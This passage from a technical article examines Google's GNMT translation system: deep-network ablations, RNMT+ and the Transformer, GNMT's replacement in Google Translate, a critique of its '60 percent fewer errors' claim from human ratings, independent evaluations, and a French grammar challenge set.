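| Alternating | GNMT-style | 174 | 26.4 |

A deeper encoder raised the score by 0.5 to 1.2 points, depending on the design and the test set. A GNMT-style decoder alone added only about 0.2. A network with GNMT's layout in both the encoder and decoder had more than twice the parameters of the shallow one and scored about 0.3 points higher.

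The last two rows share the same decoder and differ only in the encoder, so the gap between them measures how much quality Google gave up for speed. The alternating encoder scored 0.8 points higher with 38 million fewer parameters. With a shallow decoder, though, its lead was under 0.2 points, and Miceli Barone and colleagues found no consistent difference in quality among the deep encoders. They don't report repeated runs, and if their results varied between runs as much as GNMT's seem to have, 0.2 points would be noise.

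The models were trained on a single GPU, where GNMT's layout, designed for eight, has no speed advantage. It was slightly slower, at 1,280 words a second compared with 1,400 for the alternating encoder with the same decoder.

Their best network combined stacking with a second kind of depth, several GRU steps for each token. It averaged 26.8 with about as many parameters as the GNMT imitation. Doubling the alternating network to eight layers on each side didn't help. It scored 26.3 with 275 million parameters.

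Deep decoders improved the training objective more reliably than they improved BLEU. Miceli Barone and colleagues suspected that deep decoders handle fine points of grammar that BLEU misses. They tested grammar only once, on subject-verb agreement, to check whether using several GRU steps for each token does harm. The extra steps put more computation between distant words, so the decoder might lose track of the subject before it reaches the verb. The researchers gave each network a human translation and a copy in which the verb had the wrong grammatical number, and recorded which of the two got the higher probability. With at least 16 words between subject and verb, the network with a shallow decoder gave the correct verb the higher probability in 91.6 percent of 560 cases, a network with the extra steps in just over 92.5 percent, and their best network in 94.3 percent. The extra steps therefore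 did no visible harm. The best network's lead over the shallow one is about 15 sentences, which is only weak evidence that deep decoders handle grammar better.

### Beyond six layers

A later Google experiment helps explain why adding layers so often failed to raise the score. Bapna, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deeper Neural Machine Translation Models with Transparent Attention*, trained recurrent networks with encoders of 6, 12, 16 and 20 layers, all with 512 nodes. Their English-to-German scores on newstest2014 hardly changed, at 26.63, 26.32, 26.49 and 26.33 respectively.

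They suspected that the correction signal during training was not reaching the lower encoder layers in good shape. In GNMT and its descendants, the decoder attends only to the encoder's top layer, so the signal has to travel down through every layer in turn. Their remedy, transparent attention, gives the decoder a learned average of all the layers:

$$z_t = \sum_{i=0}^{N} s_i\, h_t^i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{W_i}}{\sum_{k=0}^{N} e^{W_k}}$$

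Here $h_t^i$ is the output of encoder layer $i$ at position $t$, with the wordpiece vectors as layer 0, and $N$ is the number of layers. The model learns one number $W_i$ per layer. Every layer now has a direct connection to the decoder, so part of the gradient reaches each layer without passing through the layers above it.

| Encoder layers | Ordinary attention | Transparent attention |
|---|---|---|
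| 6 | 26.63 | 26.61 |
| 12 | 26.32 | 26.87 |
| 16 | 26.49 | 27.07 |
| 20 | 26.33 | 27.33 |

With transparent attention, adding layers began to raise the score, but slowly. Fourteen more layers added 0.7 points, whereas doubling the width of the six-layer network to 1,024 nodes added 1.9 but required three times as many parameters. In a second test, on Czech-to-English translation, transparent attention added about a point even at six layers, and further layers added almost nothing. Bapna and colleagues called their comparison of wide and deep networks inconclusive.

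In the same experiments, removing residual connections lowered the six-layer network's score by only 0.3 points on German, but networks of 12 or more layers failed to train without them. GNMT, with eight layers, falls between those two cases, and its residual connections were probably important for getting it to train at all, as Wu and colleagues said. The evidence that eight layers translated better than four or six is much weaker.

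### An improved GNMT

By 2018 Google could train recurrent networks much better than in 2016. Chen and colleagues, six of whom had also co-written the GNMT paper, called their improved version RNMT+. Besides its six bidirectional encoder layers, it borrowed four techniques from newer systems:

- **Synchronous training.** All of RNMT+'s replicas work from the same parameters, and the system combines their gradients into one update, which avoids the out-of-date gradients of GNMT's training.
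- **Label smoothing.** Ordinary training pushes the network to give the human translation's next token a probability of 1. Label smoothing sets the target at about 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary, so the network has less reason to become overconfident.
- **Multi-head attention.** At each step, GNMT computes one weighted average of the encoder's vectors. RNMT+ computes four, each with its own weights, so one could follow a noun while another follows its adjective.
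- **Layer normalisation**, which Miceli Barone and colleagues also used.

RNMT+ scored 41.00 on French and 28.49 on German, compared with 38.95 and 24.67 for the GNMT result listed beside it. A single RNMT+ network nearly matched Google's ensemble of eight refined GNMT models on French and beat it by more than two points on German.

Chen and colleagues then removed the techniques one at a time on French:

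| | RNMT+ | Large Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 41.00 | 40.73 |
| Without label smoothing | 40.33 | 40.49 |
| Without multi-head attention | 40.44 | 39.83 |
| Without synchronous training | 39.68 | Unstable |
| Without layer normalisation | Unstable | Unstable |

Removing synchronous training lowered RNMT+'s score the most, by 1.32 points, and removing label smoothing lowered it by 0.67. Neither technique changes the design of the network. The two losses total 1.99 points, almost the whole 2.05-point gap between RNMT+ and GNMT. Such losses don't simply add up, since the techniques may overlap or depend on one another, but they suggest that much of what GNMT lacked was a better training method, and that its architecture could have scored well above 38.95. Retraining the original design with the new methods would have settled this, but Chen and colleagues didn't report doing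 so.

"The Best of Both Worlds" quoted GNMT's scores from the 2016 paper and did not rerun the system, so the gap is less exact than it looks. GNMT's French score of 38.95 is an average over eight separate networks. The RNMT+ score is an average over 21 consecutive checks of one network, taken half an hour apart once it had converged. Its margin of ±0.05 therefore measures how much one run fluctuated and gives little indication of how another run would turn out. GNMT's best single run scored 39.37, which would narrow the French gap to 1.6 points. The German gap of 3.8 points is too large for such details to matter much.

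Small differences in text processing also affect comparisons between papers. Chen and colleagues did not clean up their system's output, but found that cleaning it up, for example by standardising punctuation, could add about 0.6 points, as much as they gained from multi-head attention.

### Against the Transformer

The Transformer beat GNMT's published scores within a year. Chen and colleagues retrained the Transformer in the same software as RNMT+, with the same prepared data, so comparing those two models is much fairer than comparing the Transformer with GNMT.

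| | French BLEU | German BLEU | Parameters, millions | French training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (quoted) | 38.95 | 24.67 | 278 | 6 days, 96 K80 GPUs |
| Small Transformer | 39.43 | 27.26 | 93 | 90 hours, 16 P100 GPUs |
| Large Transformer | 40.73 | 27.94 | 375 | 120 hours, 16 P100 GPUs |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 379 | 120 hours, 32 P100 GPUs |

The small Transformer beat GNMT by 0.5 BLEU points on French and 2.6 on German, with a third of the parameters. The German training set is an eighth the size of the French one, so the newer methods seem to have helped more when there was less training data.

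RNMT+ then beat the large Transformer by 0.3 points on French and 0.6 on German, with about the same number of parameters. On French, it needed twice as many GPUs for the same training time. Per GPU, it processed 30 sentence pairs a second, compared with the Transformer's 50. So in 2018 a recurrent design like GNMT's could still match the Transformer in quality, but it needed more computation to train.

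Chen and colleagues next exchanged the two halves of the networks:

| Encoder | Decoder | French BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | 40.73 |
| Recurrent | Recurrent | 41.00 |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 41.12 |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 39.92 |

"The Best of Both Worlds" (2018) concluded that the Transformer makes the better encoder and the recurrent network the better decoder. The evidence for the decoder is stronger. The recurrent decoder scored higher with either encoder, by 0.4 and 1.1 BLEU points. The Transformer encoder had a clear lead only when paired with a Transformer decoder. With the recurrent decoder, its lead was 0.12 points, less than the fluctuation within a single run.

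More complex combinations scored slightly higher. A Transformer encoder stacked on top of a recurrent one reached 41.67 on French, and two encoders side by side reached 28.84 on German. Both models used a recurrent decoder.

### What replaced GNMT in Google Translate

In June 2020, Google announced in *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) that it had replaced the original GNMT system with models that use the mixed design, a Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder. It chose this design because its experiments had traced most of the Transformer's advantage to the encoder, and because the recurrent decoder was much faster at translating. Google had made the changes over the previous year, so GNMT's network was in live service for about three years.

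The new models scored on average 5 BLEU points higher than the GNMT models across more than 100 languages, and 7 points higher for the 50 languages with the least data. Caswell and Liang compared this with the gain from replacing the phrase-based system in 2016. Google's side-by-side human ratings confirmed the improvement, though the announcement doesn't include their figures.

The architecture explains only part of those 5 points, because Google changed the training data and methods at the same time. It replaced its system for collecting sentence pairs with one that favored accuracy over quantity, and it trained the models on progressively cleaner text. For languages with little data, it added back-translation, in which a model translates ordinary text into another language to create extra training pairs. It also added a single large model for these languages that shared what it learned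 across all the languages. Google published no breakdown of what each change added.

The new models also handled nonsense input better. For a single Telugu character repeated many times, an old model produced "Shenzhen Shenzhen Shaw International Airport (SSH)", while the new one spelled out the repeated sound as "Sh sh sh".

General-purpose language models were the next replacement. In August 2025, *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate* (Sheets, 2025) announced live conversation features built on Google's Gemini models. By then people were translating around a trillion words a month with Google's products. Google began using Gemini for ordinary text translation on 12 December 2025, first in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 other languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and German. *Bringing state-of-the-art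 Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) emphasised idioms such as "stealing my thunder", which a literal translation gets wrong.

Google kept an older model available beside Gemini. In an early rollout on iPhones, users could choose between "Fast" and "Advanced", which used Gemini, according to Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations*. Advanced initially worked only between English and French and between English and Spanish. By mid-September 2026, Android phones in Japan also had the choice, with the options named "Advanced" and "Classic", according to 石井 (2026), *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】*. Google's paid service for businesses still uses a neural translation model by default, but customers can choose a Gemini-based model fine-tuned for translation instead, as Google Cloud's *compare models* explains.

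Google began rolling out its speech translation model, Gemini 4 Live Translate, worldwide on 2 December 2026, the day Li and Crew announced it in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). In Google's tests on 12 language pairs, the translated audio started after 1.83 seconds, down from 3.20 for the previous model, according to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026). An automatic quality score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 out of 1. GNMT handled only text, so neither result can be compared with its scores.

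None of these announcements identifies the network behind "Classic" or the default business model. Either could still use a recurrent decoder like the one Google kept in 2020.

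## Human ratings and the 60 percent error reduction

Google's claim that GNMT made 60 percent fewer translation errors is based on people's ratings of translations from 0 to 6, not a count of errors. The figure means that GNMT closed 60 percent of the gap in average score between the phrase-based system and human translators.

### The rating scale

Google's raters were fluent in both languages. They saw a source sentence with several translations of it side by side and gave each translation a score. Wu and colleagues define four points on the scale:

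| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 6 | Perfect: the meaning matches the source completely and the grammar is correct |
| 4 | Keeps most of the meaning, but may have some grammar mistakes |
| 2 | Keeps some of the meaning, but misses significant parts |
| 0 | Complete nonsense |

By these definitions, a clumsy translation that conveys most of the meaning should score about 4, and a fluent one that omits something important should score about 2. BLEU cannot make that distinction. But averaging the scores treats the step from 2 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 6, and a reader who needs to understand a text might disagree.

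### Ratings on the WMT'14 sentences

In the first of two studies, raters scored four French translations of each of 500 English sentences from newstest2014. The phrase-based translations came from the University of Edinburgh's 2014 system, and both GNMT versions were ensembles of eight networks.

| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 3.87 |
| GNMT | 4.46 |
| GNMT after reinforcement-learning refinement | 4.44 |
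| Human reference | 4.82 |

Refinement raised the ensemble's BLEU score by 0.81 points, but raters scored the refined translations 0.02 lower. Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the sample of 500 sentences was fairly small, the BLEU gain may have been too slight for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match what people perceive as quality. Their data can't separate these explanations. A difference of 0.02 is too small to show that refinement did harm, but the result gave Google no reason to do the extra training.

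Wu and colleagues also published five of the rated sentences and disagreed with some of the scores. One source sentence was "She was spotted three days later by a dog walker trapped in the quarry". The phrase-based translation has a grammatical mistake (*repéré* should be *repérée*), and in it the dog walker, not the woman, is trapped in the quarry (*un promeneur de chien piégé dans la carrière*). It scored 6, while the human translation scored 5. GNMT got the grammar right but turned the dog walker into a dog sled (*un traîneau à chiens*), and scored 2.

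In another of the five, recent events had "unnerved" foreign investors, but GNMT wrote that the events had attracted them (*ont attiré*). That also scored 2. Both translations are grammatical French with a wrong word that changes the meaning. The raters were more forgiving when an Airbus manager said that Boeing wanted to "cram more seats in" and GNMT translated this as creating more seats (*créer plus de sièges*), which scored 6.

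### Ratings of the production models

The 60 percent figure comes from the second study, which used models trained on Google's production data. Raters compared the phrase-based system then running Google Translate, a single unrefined GNMT model, and translations by people fluent in both languages. For each language pair, Google took 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news websites. The last column below is calculated from Google's averages.

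| Direction | Phrase-based | GNMT | Human | Improvement, as published | Improvement, measured against a perfect 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
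| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

Wu and colleagues call the published percentages "relative improvement" and don't print a formula, but the numbers fit this one:

$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{S_{\text{GNMT}} - S_{\text{phrase-based}}}{S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{phrase-based}}}$$

where each $S$ is an average score. For English to French, GNMT gained 5.295 − 4.932 = 0.363 points. The human translations were 5.496 − 4.932 = 0.564 points above the phrase-based system, and 0.363 / 0.564 is 64 percent. The same calculation on the WMT'14 ratings gives 62 percent for the unrefined ensemble.

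The six published percentages average 69%, so the abstract's figure of "an average of 60%" understates the results in the table. Elsewhere the paper describes the reduction as "more than 60%", which is not true of English to Chinese.

#### The choice of denominator

Dividing by the distance to the human score treats human translation as the best possible result, so whatever keeps human translations below 6 doesn't count as error. Dividing by the distance to a perfect score instead gives an error reduction of 0.363 / (6 − 4.932) = 34 percent for English to French, about half the published figure. This version assumes that a score of 6 is attainable and that every point below it is due to errors in the translation.

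Whether the human score or a perfect 6 is the better ceiling depends on why the human translations scored only about 5. Wu and colleagues suggest ambiguous sentences, raters who apply the scale differently, and translators of varying skill. Confused or strict raters would probably mark down GNMT as well, which would make the human score a fair ceiling. Weak translators would make that ceiling too low and the published percentages too high. The choice matters most for Chinese to English, where the human translations averaged only 4.636 and the error reduction is 60 percent measured against the human score but 25 percent measured against a perfect 6.

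The published formula also gives large percentages wherever the old system was already close to the human score. French to English had the smallest gain of the six directions, 0.297 points, but the second-highest percentage, while Chinese to English had the largest gain, 0.569 points, but the second-lowest percentage.

#### How certain the scores are

Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and no measure of how much the scores varied. Their histogram for English to Spanish shows a wide spread even for the human translations. Assuming, as a guess, that the difference between the scores of two translations of the same sentence has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average difference over 500 sentences would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.09.

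GNMT's gains over the phrase-based system, from 0.30 to 0.57 points, are far larger than the uncertainty in the ratings, but its deficits against the human translations are sometimes smaller. For French to English, the deficit is 0.061. If the true deficit were 0.15, the relative improvement would be 58 percent instead of 83, and if GNMT were 0.03 ahead of the human translations, it would be 108 percent. The finding that GNMT beat the phrase-based system in all six directions is therefore solid, but the individual percentages are much less certain.

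The test itself also has limits. Wu and colleagues describe the sentences as "relatively simplistic and isolated" and leave difficult cases and longer inputs for future work. They also note that raters didn't always fully understand the source sentences, which they saw without context. They don't report how many people rated each sentence, how often the raters agreed, or which language each text was originally written in. Google released neither the sentences nor the ratings, so nobody outside the company can check the averages or rerun the test with other raters.

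### How Google and the press worded the claim

The abstract of the paper, which is subtitled *Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation*, limits the 60 percent to "isolated simple sentences". In the launch announcement, Le and Schuster wrote that GNMT cut errors by "more than 55%-85%" on several major language pairs. They mentioned that the sentences were sampled from Wikipedia and news sites, but did not describe them as simple. They also did not say that the percentages were relative to human scores, so a reader would naturally think that GNMT had eliminated more than half of all mistakes.

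The trade press went a little further. Slator's *Google Neural Machine Translation*, written at launch, called the claims bold and summarised them by saying that GNMT "now almost matches human translation". It quoted Wu and colleagues' remark that human and GNMT translations are "nearly indistinguishable" in some cases, but left out the rest of the sentence, which limits the remark to the simple sentences in the experiment. Slator did report the sample size and the raters' trouble understanding some sentences.

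### Hofstadter's objection

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, a January 2018 essay in The Atlantic, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested the live service on passages he had chosen and translated himself. He argued that the program was a long way from real understanding.

One passage came from a memoir by the Chinese playwright Yang Jiang about her husband, Qian Zhongshu, who had joined a committee translating Mao's works. Teach You Backwards' *South Study Walking* reprints this part of the essay. In the Chinese, Qian still supervised graduate students, but Google Translate wrote "He is still a graduate student". The second character of his given name means "book", and a sentence in which he speaks uneasily to his wife became "the book of fear in the book said to me". A phrase for a Qing emperor's aide became "South study walking", a nearly literal rendering of its characters.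 Hofstadter didn't know the phrase and had to look it up.

*Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* (New Savanna, 2018) quotes a shorter test about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so both cars are *sa voiture*, and a translator has to see that the contrast between the owners matters and add words to keep it.

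Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, replied in Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) that no sensible person expects a machine to match a skilled translator, and that the service is useful for getting the gist of a text. He ran the same passage and got slightly different English, in which Qian "still holds the post of graduate student" and the phrase for the aide is "Southern study walk". Mair labelled his own output the regular version and Hofstadter's the deep learning version, so they may have come from different models. Google had by then used GNMT for Chinese to English for more than a year, but neither writer could tell exactly which model had produced his translation.

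Hofstadter's examples are good evidence of what the system couldn't do, but a few literary passages picked by a critic are a poor guide to how well it translated the average news sentence, which is what Google measured. The examples are still a reason not to read the paper's subtitle as a claim about translation in general.

One commenter on Mair's post pointed out that many people use Google Translate to write in languages they don't know, so they can't tell when the result is gibberish.

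### Microsoft's parity claim and the replies

Google had said only that GNMT was approaching human quality. In March 2018, Microsoft said its system had reached it for Chinese-to-English news. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defines parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Small tests make this definition easier to satisfy because they often miss real differences. If the margin of ±0.09 estimated above is about right, GNMT would have met the definition for French to English and English to Spanish on Google's own ratings.

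Microsoft's test is more useful as an outside measurement of Google Translate. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence and one English translation, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Every translation in the comparison received at least 1,827 ratings. Microsoft collected Google's output on 16 October 2017, when GNMT had been live for Chinese-to-English translation for a year.

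| Translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Human translation from scratch | 68.5 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 |
| Original human reference from WMT | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's live service | 56.0 |
| Google Translate | 54.1 |

In Microsoft's ratings on a public news test, Google Translate was 14.4 points out of 100 behind the best human translation. In Google's own ratings for Chinese to English, the deficit was 0.373 points out of 6, or 6 percent of the scale. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the sentences, raters and questions differed and Microsoft is a competitor, but GNMT's deficit looks larger on the news test than on Google's simpler sentences.

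#### Rating whole documents

That August, two groups re-examined Microsoft's claim, both using the translations it had released. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested only Microsoft's best research system. Professional translators compared a human and a machine translation into English and chose the better one or declared a tie. They judged both single sentences and whole news articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Some raters saw the Chinese and judged how well each translation conveyed its meaning, while others saw only the English and judged how well it read.

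| Question and unit | Preferred human | Preferred machine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 0.244 |
| Meaning, whole documents | 104 | 74 | below 0.05 |
| English style, single sentences | 106 | 66 | below 0.01 |
| English style, whole documents | 99 | 44 | below 0.001 |

(The table leaves out ties.)

Raters judging meaning scored the machine slightly above the human translator on single sentences, a difference that could easily be chance, but clearly below on whole documents. In an article about an app, the human translator consistently called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one sentence containing one of the machine's names may find nothing wrong with it.

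The raters often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.13 and 0.32 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but support for the machine dropped on both questions. GNMT also translated each sentence on its own, and its raters saw sentences one at a time, so they could not penalise inconsistency between sentences. A document-level test would probably have widened the gap between GNMT and human translators too, though nobody ran one on Google's data.

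#### Rating by professionals

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, tested Google Translate as well as Microsoft's system, again using output from October 2017. They also listed the GNMT paper's subtitle first among several "hyperbolic claims" by large developers. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 49 articles, reading the sentences in order. Toral and colleagues converted these rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that rates competitors by their wins and losses against each other.

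| Ratings included | Human | Microsoft | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles originally in English | 0.77 | 1.06 | −1.83 |
| Articles originally in Chinese | 1.94 | 1.20 | −3.14 |
| Originally in Chinese, professionals only | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Originally in Chinese, non-professionals only | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |

Half of the Chinese test sentences were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the articles that began in English were easier for the machines. On those articles, Microsoft's system scored higher than the human translation, though not significantly. On articles written in Chinese, the human translation scored clearly higher, and its lead over Google Translate was about twice as large as on the articles that began in English (5.1 against 2.6). Google's production test may have had the same bias, because Wikipedia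 articles and news stories are often translated from another language.

The professionals also rated the human translation further ahead of Google Translate than the others did (5.7 against 3.6), and they agreed with one another more often (a kappa of 0.254 against 0.130). TrueSkill scores have no fixed unit, so the ratios are only a rough guide, and the study was small, with five evaluators and one translation direction. Google described its raters only as fluent in both languages, which fits Toral and colleagues' more lenient group.

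They recommended that future tests use professional translators, whole documents, texts originally written in the source language, and reference translations made from scratch by experienced professionals. As far as Wu and colleagues describe it, Google's test of GNMT followed none of the first three recommendations. If raters had marked and counted individual errors, the counts could have directly supported a statement like "60 percent fewer errors."

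### Ratings from hospitals

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) tested the service after its switch to GNMT. They used it to translate 100 sets of instructions, 647 sentences in all, that emergency doctors had written for patients going home. Bilingual translators put the results back into English, and clinicians judged whether the content was still accurate and whether a mistake could harm the patient.

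| | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate sentences | 92% | 81% |
| Sentences with potential for significant harm | 2% | 8% |

One instruction told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they could talk to their kidney doctor. In medical English, "hold" means to stop taking a drug for now. The Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking it, and the clinicians rated the mistake as potentially life-threatening. Some failures came from the doctor's own typing errors, such as "You have a low back stain" instead of "strain". An English reader would probably correct this without noticing, but Google Translate translated the word as "stain". Spelling and grammar mistakes in the English were the only feature that reliably predicted an inaccurate translation.

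An earlier study had found Google Translate 60 percent accurate on patient education materials in Spanish, with serious errors in 4 percent. The texts were different, so the increase to 92 percent may overstate or understate GNMT's contribution, but Google's ratings also showed an improvement. Khoong and colleagues did not test human translators, so their study can't be used to judge how close GNMT came to human accuracy.

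Accuracy was much lower for some less widely used languages. Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, translated 20 common discharge instructions into seven languages and asked 20 bilingual volunteers from outside health care to explain them. Spanish translations kept the overall meaning 94 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for Chinese, 67.5 percent for Farsi and 55 percent for Armenian. One Armenian translation told patients to take an anti-tank missile for pain instead of ibuprofen.

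Only two people rated the Armenian translations and two the Farsi, and they rated the same 20 sentences, so these percentages are rough. Taira and colleagues gathered the ratings between March 2019 and February 2020, while Google was replacing GNMT, so some translations may have come from the newer models. Their Spanish and Chinese results almost match Khoong and colleagues' figures of 92 and 81 percent. The six translation directions in Google's ratings all involved languages with very large amounts of training data, so the 60 percent figure doesn't measure GNMT's improvement on languages like Armenian.

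## English to French: 108 sentences written to test grammar

Google's raters gave each translation one overall score, so their averages don't show which constructions GNMT translated well and which it got wrong. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, set out to measure this. Working at the National Research Council Canada, they wrote 108 short English sentences, each containing one known difficulty for translation into French. They ran the sentences through Google Translate in December 2016, a few weeks after Google had extended GNMT to French. Google Translate handled the difficulty correctly 68 percent of the time. The team's own neural system managed 53 percent and its phrase-based system 31. (Foster worked at Google by the time the paper came out.)

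### How the test works

Ordinary test sets sample real text. Most of their sentences are fairly easy, and a hard one usually mixes several problems, so it is difficult to tell from a low score what went wrong. A challenge set is a small collection of sentences, each of which experts write to be hard in one known way. Researchers had built similar test suites for translation software by 1990.

Each sentence in the Canadian set contains a structural divergence, a point where natural French needs a different grammatical structure from the English. One example is "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us". English "should" has a single form, but the French verb has to be plural to agree with *appels* ("calls"). The singular noun *mère* ("mother") comes right before the verb, so a system that relies on nearby words will probably choose the singular. The phrase-based system used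 the singular (*aurait dû*), while Google Translate used the correct plural (*auraient dû*).

Three bilingual native speakers of French rated the output. For each English sentence, they saw a reference translation with the relevant words highlighted and a question, in this case whether the verb agreed with its subject. They answered yes or no for each of four systems, without knowing which system produced which translation, and ignored all other mistakes. If a translation avoided the difficulty, they could answer "not applicable".

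The researchers used only words that occurred at least 100 times in their own training text, so that rare vocabulary would not cause failures. The two exceptions were "spilt", which occurred 58 times and is part of an idiom, and "guitared", an invented verb that tests how a system handles an unseen word.

All three raters gave the same answer for 89 percent of the translations. The narrow questions probably helped them agree, since the professional translators in Läubli and colleagues' study compared whole translations and often disagreed.

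Judging the actual output also has advantages over the probability test that Miceli Barone and colleagues used for agreement. Outsiders can't run that test on Google Translate because it shows only the finished translation. The test can also miss errors, since a network may give a correct sentence a higher probability than a faulty copy and still make the mistake in its own translation.

### The systems and their scores

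The Canadian team trained its own systems on 12.1 million English-French sentence pairs, a third of the public WMT'14 set. Its phrase-based system stored phrases of up to seven words, could move words up to seven places, and used a language model based on five-word sequences. A variant added another language model, trained on 15.9 million extra lines of French. The team's neural system had attention and 172 million parameters, but only one recurrent layer each in the encoder and decoder. GNMT had eight in each, and Google trained it on a far larger corpus.

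The researchers could not know exactly which Google model they were testing, because English to French may have been one of the pairs that used a multilingual network.

| Type of divergence | Phrase-based | Local neural | Google Translate | All three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-syntactic (word endings) | 16% | 72% | 65% | 94% |
| Lexico-syntactic (words that rearrange the sentence) | 42% | 52% | 62% | 94% |
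| Purely syntactic (sentence patterns) | 33% | 40% | 75% | 81% |
| Overall | 31% | 53% | 68% | 89% |

These rates count every rater's answer separately. Isabelle and colleagues also report results by majority vote, which count a translation as correct if at least two raters answered yes. The tables below use the majority vote, with the published percentages converted into numbers of sentences. Google Translate got 72 of the 108 right, the local neural system 54 and the phrase-based system 32. The two ways of counting can differ by as much as seven points within one type of divergence. Split votes presumably explain some of this, but seven points is a lot for sentences on which the raters nearly always agreed.

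### Word endings

French marks grammatical information on many words that English leaves unmarked. A French verb typically has more than 30 forms, while an English verb has four or five, so a translation system has to work out the missing information from the rest of the sentence. Linguists call these differences morpho-syntactic divergences.

| What the sentences test | Sentences | Phrase-based | Local neural | Google |
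|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement past an intervening noun ("calls from his mother") | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Adjectives after "ask" or "promise" | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two verbs or adjectives with one subject | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Joined subjects ("the cat and the dog") | 12 | 2 | 11 | 9 |
| Past participles | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Subjunctive | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 5 | 22 | 21 |

Both neural systems did far better than the phrase-based one, as expected if short phrases cause agreement errors. For "The woman was very tall and extremely strong", the phrase-based system paired a masculine adjective with a feminine one (*gentil* and *forte*), while the neural systems made both adjectives feminine.

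The local system did better than Google on joined subjects that mix grammatical persons. In French, the first person takes precedence over the second, and the second over the third, so "Paul and I" takes a first-person plural verb. For "Paul and I could easily be convinced to join you", Google Translate wrote *Paul et moi pourrait*, with a third-person singular verb. The local system got the person and number right (*Paul et moi avons*), but changed "could easily be convinced" into a statement about the past. Google made the same mistake with "You and he could be surprised by her findings" (*Vous et lui pourrait*), where the local system wrote the correct *pourriez*. Both failed on "We and they are on different courses", which the local system translated as *Nous et nous sommes*, "we and we are".

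The local system leads Google on word endings by 7 points in the published rates, but by only one sentence when sentences are scored by majority vote. The two systems' results differ on five of the 29 sentences, so the lead may well be due to chance.

Two of those five involve past participles. After the auxiliary *avoir*, a French participle agrees with the object only if the object comes before it. "The house that John has visited" therefore needs *visitée*, and "The woman that your brother saw in the corridor" needs *vue*. Google wrote *vue* correctly but left the ending off *visitée*, while the local system wrote *visitée* correctly but left the ending off *vue*.

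#### "Promise" and "provided that"

All the systems made the same adjective agreement error with "promise". In "She asked her brother not to be arrogant", the adjective describes the brother, so French uses the masculine *arrogant*. In "She promised her brother not to be arrogant", it describes the woman, so French requires the feminine *arrogante*. Every system wrote *arrogant* in both sentences. They also used masculine adjectives for a woman who promised her doctor to remain active and for a mother who promised a father to drive more prudently.

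GNMT succeeded on only one of the four sentences, the one with "asked", where the masculine was correct. The other three required the feminine. The noun nearest the adjective is masculine in all four, so these results can't show whether GNMT copied that noun's gender or defaulted to the masculine, which is more frequent in French text.

French uses a verb form called the subjunctive after certain expressions, including *à condition que* ("provided that"). "He will come provided that you come too" therefore needs *veniez*, but GNMT produced the ordinary form, *venez*. It used the subjunctive correctly after "it is unfortunate that" and "I requested that". GNMT seems to have learned the correct form for particular expressions, but not for *à condition que*, which Isabelle and colleagues describe as highly frequent.

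### Words that rearrange the sentence

Some words, mostly verbs, require a different sentence structure in French than in English. In these cases, called lexico-syntactic divergences, a system can choose the right French verb and still mistranslate the sentence by keeping the English structure.

| What the sentences test | Sentences | Phrase-based | Local neural | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Miss" (a person or place) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
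| Verbs with two objects ("told the kids a nice story") | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Fail to" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Manner of movement ("swim across") | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Know" | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Clauses such as "believes Bill to be dishonest" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
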